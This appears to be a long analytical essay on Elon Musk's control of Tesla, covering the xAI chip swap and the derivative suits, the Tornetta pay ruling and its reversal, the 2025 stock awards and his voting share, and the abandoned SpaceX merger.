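The clearest evidence that Musk might put his other companies first emerged in the week before the 2024 vote. CNBC, citing internal Nvidia emails, reported that he had arranged for X to receive 12,000 AI chips reserved for Tesla, and for Tesla to get chips that X had ordered for later delivery in exchange. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips at the time, so they would have sat in a warehouse.

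If Musk was right that Tesla couldn't plug the chips in yet, it may have lost little. But scarce chips are valuable even before a company can use them, and Musk was deciding for both sides. Directors with no interest in X or xAI could have approved the swap, perhaps with a fee paid to Tesla. The emails were from December 2023, so the diversion came weeks before he wrote that he would prefer to build outside Tesla.

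Shareholders filed two derivative suits, which are lawsuits brought on the company's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarises their claims. Rhode Island's public pension fund sued on 10 June 2024, alleging that Musk had usurped a corporate opportunity by founding xAI and had misused Tesla's assets by hiring its employees for Twitter and xAI. Three days later, a Cleveland pension fund and two individual investors also sued over xAI, alleging in addition that Musk had diverted Tesla's chips and used its data to develop xAI's products. Both groups of plaintiffs also accused Tesla's directors of failing to supervise him.

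No court has decided whether these claims are true. Hours after the Cleveland fund filed its suit, shareholders approved Tesla's move to Texas and a bylaw requiring derivative suits to go to Texas courts. Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the cases on 13 April 2026 because of that bylaw. The investors argued that they had sued in the right place under the rules in force at the time, but David answered that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court. Tesla had announced the bylaw before anyone sued, and it took effect before the defendants appeared or any real litigation took place.

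The investors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 13 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

### Who can still sue

If the dismissal stands, the investors can refile in Texas. Tesla concedes that Delaware law would still govern the merits of claims about events before the move, so a Texas judge would apply the *Guth* and *Broz* test to the founding of xAI in 2023. Texas law would govern claims that Musk diverted anything after June 2024.

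The greater difficulty is getting a case heard. A Texas law of May 2025 lets listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for shareholders to bring derivative suits. Tesla adopted the 3 percent maximum within days, and a proposal to repeal the threshold failed at its November 2025 meeting. In Delaware, a shareholder with a single share can bring such a suit, but must usually show that the board could not judge the matter impartially.

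Three percent of Tesla costs tens of billions of dollars, far more than a fund like Rhode Island's could put into one stock. Investors may combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but they would need help from some of the largest institutions. Vanguard and BlackRock each own enough to sue alone, but big index-fund managers seldom sue. Small holders cannot easily avoid the rule by suing for their own losses, because a stolen corporate opportunity injures the company and the claim therefore belongs to the company.

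Tesla could argue that Texas's threshold applies to a refiled xAI suit, even though the investors first sued before it existed. The investors told the Delaware court that they expected Tesla to argue for rules in Texas that were less favourable to them. David declined to compare the two states' laws because shareholders had chosen Texas themselves. But they made that choice in June 2024, 11 months before Texas created the threshold.

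### Tesla buys into xAI

While the suits over xAI were pending, Tesla became an investor in the company. Some shareholders had proposed the investment, and Denholm said in October 2025 that the board would consider the result of the vote but would not be bound by it. More shares were voted for the proposal than against it, but abstentions left it short of the required majority. Tesla agreed on 16 January 2026 to invest $2 billion anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk said on that month's earnings call, "We’re just doing what shareholders asked us to do, pretty much."

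Tesla executives said the deal would spare the company from spending as much on its own AI, and Musk said xAI would help Tesla manage fleets of driverless cars and Optimus robots. In March, in posts that Teslarati quoted, he described a joint project called Digital Optimus, which is software that operates a computer. Tesla's AI handles quick actions on the screen, while xAI's Grok model directs the work.

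These are sensible commercial reasons for a partnership, and a company can buy technology from a supplier without having any claim to the supplier's business. But they also help the plaintiffs, because if Tesla needs xAI's models to run its cars and robots, it is harder to argue that developing them was outside Tesla's line of business. On the plaintiffs' theory, Musk should have offered the business to Tesla in 2023, and Tesla instead paid $2 billion for a small part of it.

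SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, before Tesla's purchase of a stake in xAI had closed, and on 12 March Tesla received SpaceX stock instead. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026) put the holding at 18,990,195 Class A shares in May, and Electrek (2026) reported that this was less than 1 percent of SpaceX. Tesla's shareholders therefore own less than 1 percent of any value that xAI creates inside SpaceX. Tesla recorded an unrealised gain of $1.005 billion on the holding in the second quarter, according to Quartz (2026), equal to about half of what it had paid.

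A merger would have given them a larger share, but Tesla and SpaceX ended their talks on 7 December 2026 after failing to agree on a price. Each company had left the negotiations to a special committee, and Musk stayed out because of his conflicts of interest, according to Landymore (2026) in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that Tesla's stock fell more than 10 percent. Musk still runs both companies and must decide which one gets his next idea.

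## The Delaware pay case and the awards that were to supply the votes

With a second class of shares ruled out, the board could raise Musk's voting share only by giving him more ordinary stock. Companies usually give chief executives stock as pay, so any argument about his votes also involved his pay.

Musk had mentioned 25 percent in an earlier pay discussion. In November 2017, while Tesla was designing the 2018 award, he emailed the company's general counsel that his stake should go from about 20 percent to about 30. He expected later share issues to reduce this to "more like 25% or so in 10 years", according to the email, which McCormick (2024) quotes in *Tornetta v. Musk*. He then reduced his request a little. The 25 percent that he said in 2024 he had "roughly picked" was therefore close to the stake he had once expected the 2018 award to leave him with.

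### The 2018 award and the lawsuit

The award split Musk's options into 12 tranches, each covering 1 percent of Tesla's shares at the time. He would earn the first when Tesla's market value, then about $50 billion, reached $100 billion, and another for each further $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Each tranche also required Tesla to meet a target for revenue or adjusted earnings. Earning all 12 would have raised Musk's stake from 21.9 percent to at most 28.3 percent, and the options could have been worth up to $55.8 billion. That was more than 33 times the size of the nearest comparable plan, Musk's own from 2012.

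In March 2018, shareholders other than Musk and his brother cast 73 percent of their votes for the award. That June a shareholder, Richard Tornetta, filed a derivative suit claiming that the directors had breached their duties by granting it. Any recovery would go to Tesla. Tesla complained in *2018 CEO Performance Award*, a page from its 2024 campaign to restore the options, that Tornetta owned just nine shares, but the size of his holding had no bearing on whether he was right.

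### What the court found

Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled in the pay case on 30 January 2024, fifteen days after Musk's post. Judges normally leave executive pay to the board. But when a controlling stockholder makes a deal with his own company, Delaware law by default requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Much of the case therefore depended on whether Musk controlled Tesla.

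McCormick found that Musk controlled Tesla, "at least as to this transaction". She treated his 21.9 percent stake as significant but gave more weight to his power over the company and its directors. He was chief executive, chair and, by reputation, founder. Antonio Gracias, one of the two directors leading the work on the award, had more than $1 billion invested in Musk's companies and went on holiday with Musk's family. Todd Maron, the general counsel who carried messages between Musk and the directors, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

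Tesla's directors hardly bargained with Musk. He proposed the size of the award in a phone call in April 2017, and they did not seriously consider any other size until he changed it himself that November. At trial he described a further change as "me negotiating against myself". Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the board's compensation committee, testified that "we were not on different sides of things."

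A properly informed shareholder vote would have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta. McCormick held that the 2018 vote did not qualify, because Tesla's proxy statement called the directors who handled the award independent and left out the April phone call, which at least four earlier drafts had mentioned.

The defendants argued that the price was fair because shareholders had given up "6% for $600 billion" of growth. McCormick granted that this argument had "a lot of appeal", but replied that Musk already stood to gain over $10 billion from each $50 billion increase in Tesla's value. Musk testified that he would have stayed if shareholders had rejected the plan, and the directors had never considered whether they needed it to keep him. They also hadn't asked him to commit any set amount of time to Tesla, which Maron said would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon". McCormick concluded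 that the defendants had not proved the price fair, and ordered rescission, cancelling the whole award.

This doesn't show that a smaller award would have worked as well. Tesla's value rose more than tenfold, and neither side could settle whether it would have risen as much had Musk been paid less. The burden of proof therefore mattered a great deal, and the control finding put it on Musk and the directors.

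Musk's testimony that he would have stayed anyway also seems inconsistent with his later threat to build products elsewhere. He may have changed his mind after his stake shrank. Or he may have meant to stay at Tesla and build AI at another company, which would make the two statements consistent, but that version of the threat is the hardest to reconcile with his duties.

### Influence or control

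Musk says that 25 percent would give him influence and not control, meaning that other shareholders could still outvote him. That is true, though McCormick estimated that opponents of a 21.9 percent holder would need about 71 percent of the unaffiliated shares. Her court had now found that he controlled a major decision with less than 25 percent. They can both be right, because McCormick was asking whether the directors had acted independently of him.

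The second kind of control matters more for most of what Tesla does, because shareholders don't vote on when to release a robot or where to send a shipment of chips. If the directors defer to Musk on such decisions, he has more than influence over the outcome, and the shareholders with the other 75 percent of the votes can check him only indirectly.

*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (O'Connell, 2025) summarises the finding as a ruling that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder, but McCormick confined it to the pay deal. Musk gave up the chair later in 2018, under a settlement with the SEC, and several of the directors have since left. Still, four of the eight people who served with him on the board in April 2026 had been directors when Tesla made the 2018 award: Denholm, Ehrenpreis, James Murdoch and Musk's brother Kimbal. McCormick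 also pointed to a Delaware statute that presumes control at 20 percent unless the holder proves otherwise. A 25 percent stake would have put Musk above that threshold.

### The attempt to restore the options

Losing the options more than doubled the new stock Musk needed to reach 25 percent. If Tesla stayed in Delaware, an award large enough to replace them could face the same fairness test in the same court.

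In June 2024 the board asked shareholders to ratify the 2018 award and to move Tesla's legal home to Texas. Tesla argued that "one judge's opinion" should not override its shareholders, who it said had earned a return of about 1,100 percent from March 2018 to the end of 2023. Both proposals passed. Musk's threat to build AI elsewhere may have swayed some votes. The defendants then asked McCormick to change her ruling.

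McCormick refused on 2 December 2024. Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* gives two of her reasons: the defendants had waived the ratification defence by raising it only after the trial, and the 2024 proxy statement was materially misleading. The waiver rule is sensible, since otherwise a company could wait to see whether it lost before holding a new vote. The finding about the proxy statement was more embarrassing for Tesla, which had called the vote partly to correct its poor disclosure in 2018.

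The Tornetta case stayed in Delaware after Tesla moved to Texas, but the move made later awards harder to challenge. Tesla had adopted its 3 percent ownership minimum for derivative suits by the time it granted Musk new stock in 2025, so a shareholder with nine shares could not challenge those awards as Tornetta had challenged the 2018 one.

### The reversal of December 2025

The Delaware Supreme Court overturned the cancellation on 19 December 2025. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they took the "narrower path" and ruled only on the remedy. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* that rescission must put both sides back where they started. That was impossible because Musk had already done six years of work and shareholders could not return what they had gained from it.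 The justices also refused to count the rise in value of the stake he already owned as his pay for those years.

Tornetta had not established a right to any other remedy, so the court awarded Tesla $1. His lawyers' award fell from $345 million to about $65 million, including costs and interest.

The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) thus reinstated the award without deciding whether Musk had controlled it, so the ruling doesn't show that the 2018 process was sound or that the court agreed with McCormick about control. Her finding is still the best evidence on the question. It followed a five-day trial with 1,704 exhibits, and in earlier litigation over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar company, Delaware judges had avoided deciding whether Musk controlled Tesla.

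### Two new awards

In 2025, while the appeal was pending, Tesla set up a special committee of two directors, Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, to consider how to keep Musk. Tesla describes both as disinterested, but McCormick had found that Denholm acted as though beholden to Musk over the 2018 award, and noted that Denholm had made $280 million by selling some of the stock options she received as a director.

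The committee first responded with an interim award of 96 million restricted shares, which the board approved on 3 August 2025 under an existing stock plan. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an April 2026 amendment to its annual report, explains that the committee designed the award to "immediately deliver the voting influence" Musk wanted. He could vote the shares at once, but to keep them he had to stay in a senior role for two years and pay $23.34 per share. He would forfeit them if the courts restored his 2018 options, so that he could not be paid twice for the same work.

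A month later the board granted the much larger 2025 award of 423,743,904 restricted shares, subject to shareholders' approval. It has 12 equal tranches. Musk earns the first if Tesla's market value reaches $2 trillion and the last if it reaches $8.5 trillion. Each tranche also requires one more of these 12 operating targets:

- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving
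- one million robots delivered
- one million robotaxis in commercial operation
- eight levels of annual adjusted earnings, starting at $50 billion, the last three of which require $400 billion in three separate years

Musk can meet the targets in any order. He could earn 11 of the 12 tranches without delivering a million robots, although robots were his main public reason for wanting the votes.

Until Musk earns a tranche, Tesla's secretary votes its shares in the same proportions as everyone else's. If 60 percent of the other votes favour a proposal, the secretary casts 60 percent of these for it, so they don't affect the result. Once Musk earns the tranche, he can vote its shares as he likes, years before he can sell them. To own them outright, he must stay in a senior role until 2033 or 2035, depending on when he earned the tranche.

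The table uses Tesla's figures for the end of 2025 to show how each award changes Musk's share of the votes. It leaves out the unearned shares and assumes that Tesla issues no other stock and that Musk gives up no shares to pay taxes or the price of the awards.

| Shares Musk can vote | His shares | Total | Voting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he already held | 413 million | 3,232 million | 12.8% |
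| Plus the interim award | 509 million | 3,328 million | 15.3% |
| Plus the 2018 options instead | 717 million | 3,536 million | 20.3% |
| The 2018 options and 7 tranches of the 2025 award | 964 million | 3,784 million | 25.5% |
| The 2018 options and all 12 tranches | 1,141 million | 3,960 million | 28.8% |

Musk would pass 25 percent only with the seventh tranche, when Tesla was worth $5 trillion. This is an odd way to meet his demand, because he had said he was uncomfortable building AI and robots at Tesla without the votes, and the award gives him most of them only after Tesla has succeeded.

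### The case for the 2025 award, and against it

Tesla argued that Musk had already met his 2018 targets and had no award left to work towards. The new award gives him nothing unless Tesla becomes far more valuable. If he earned all of it, other shareholders would own about 11 percent less of the company than they would with the 2018 options alone, but Tesla would be worth about six times as much as when they voted.

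Norway's sovereign wealth fund, ISS and Glass Lewis all opposed the award. Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk’s Record $1 Tn Pay Package* reports that opponents warned the award could hurt shareholder value. McCormick's objection to the 2018 award applies here too, since a sixfold rise in Tesla's value would make Musk far richer even without new stock.

In 2018 Musk had said he would stay at Tesla, but by 2025 he had threatened to take his products elsewhere. His threat gave the directors the reason to pay him that McCormick had found they lacked in 2018. As Tesla describes it, the award requires him to remain chief executive or to run product development or operations, but does not commit him to keeping AI at Tesla. It sets no minimum hours, and he could hold one of those roles while building AI at another company.

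People also disagreed about how hard the targets were. An $8.5 trillion market value would be extraordinary, but Tesla had also called its targets very ambitious in 2018. Within months, it told investors that three of the operating targets were probable, which by its own standard meant a chance above 70 percent. By late 2026 Tesla had delivered more than 10 million vehicles, half the number the new award requires. Meeting the vehicle target would still earn Musk nothing until Tesla's market value reached $2 trillion.

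Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 with 75 percent of the vote. They also approved a replacement for the cancelled 2018 award, in case the appeal failed. Six weeks later, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 award.

### How many votes he has now

The Court of Chancery entered its final order on 18 March 2026, and on 21 April Tesla's disinterested directors determined that Musk had forfeited the interim award. His voting share was back to about 13 percent until he exercised the 2018 options in June. His April agreement with Tesla lets him vote the new shares immediately, but he must stay in a senior role until 19 January 2028 to keep them, and then hold them for five years.

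After Musk exercised the options, his voting share was reported at 19.9 percent, below the 20.3 percent in the table. The total exercise price was about $7.1 billion, and the agreement allowed Tesla to withhold shares to cover it. At a share price of $400, covering it would take about 18 million shares, enough to explain the gap. Issuing new stock to employees would also lower his share.

Dow's figure of about 22 percent is harder to match. Tesla's numbers produce 22.2 percent if one adds the options to Musk's shares but not to the company's total, the same mistake that inflated his stake in 2024. The figure of up to 29 percent comes from the last row of the table, so it describes votes he might have in the 2030s. It also assumes that he pays the offset of $334.09 per share on the 2025 award in cash. If he gave up shares instead, he would lose about one in six of the award's shares with Tesla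 valued at $8.5 trillion. The figure for votes he can cast today is 19.9 percent.

Musk's voting share could fall in 2028, when the shares from the 2018 options vest and he may owe tax on them. If he and Tesla can't agree on another plan, he can have Tesla withhold shares to cover up to half of the tax, which could lower his voting share by about a percentage point. He can also pledge shares as collateral to pay the tax and keep their votes.

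### What a merger with SpaceX would have changed

A merger with SpaceX could have taken Musk past 25 percent without his meeting any target in the 2025 award. He controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each. Based on the holdings SpaceX reported before its listing, he would have had about three quarters of the votes in the combined company if the two had merged as equals and Tesla's shareholders, including Musk, had received SpaceX stock with one vote per share.

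If the merger had counted as a change in control of Tesla, it would also have removed the operating targets from Musk's 2025 award, leaving only the market value targets. A deal that valued Tesla at $2.5 trillion, for example, could have given him two tranches, or about 71 million shares, without Tesla having to deliver any robots or robotaxis. He would have forfeited the tranches he had not earned, and all 12 if the deal valued Tesla below $2 trillion. The shares from his 2018 options would have vested at once if he still held a senior role. Musk therefore had a stake in Tesla's price that other shareholders did not, which was a good reason for him to stay out of the negotiations.

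The talks failed partly over that price. Both companies announced on 7 December 2026 that the talks had ended, and SpaceX said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Musk could still buy Tesla shares on the market, but another five percent of the company would cost him tens of billions of dollars. Otherwise he has to earn the votes through the 2025 award, and as of April 2026 he had earned none of its tranches.
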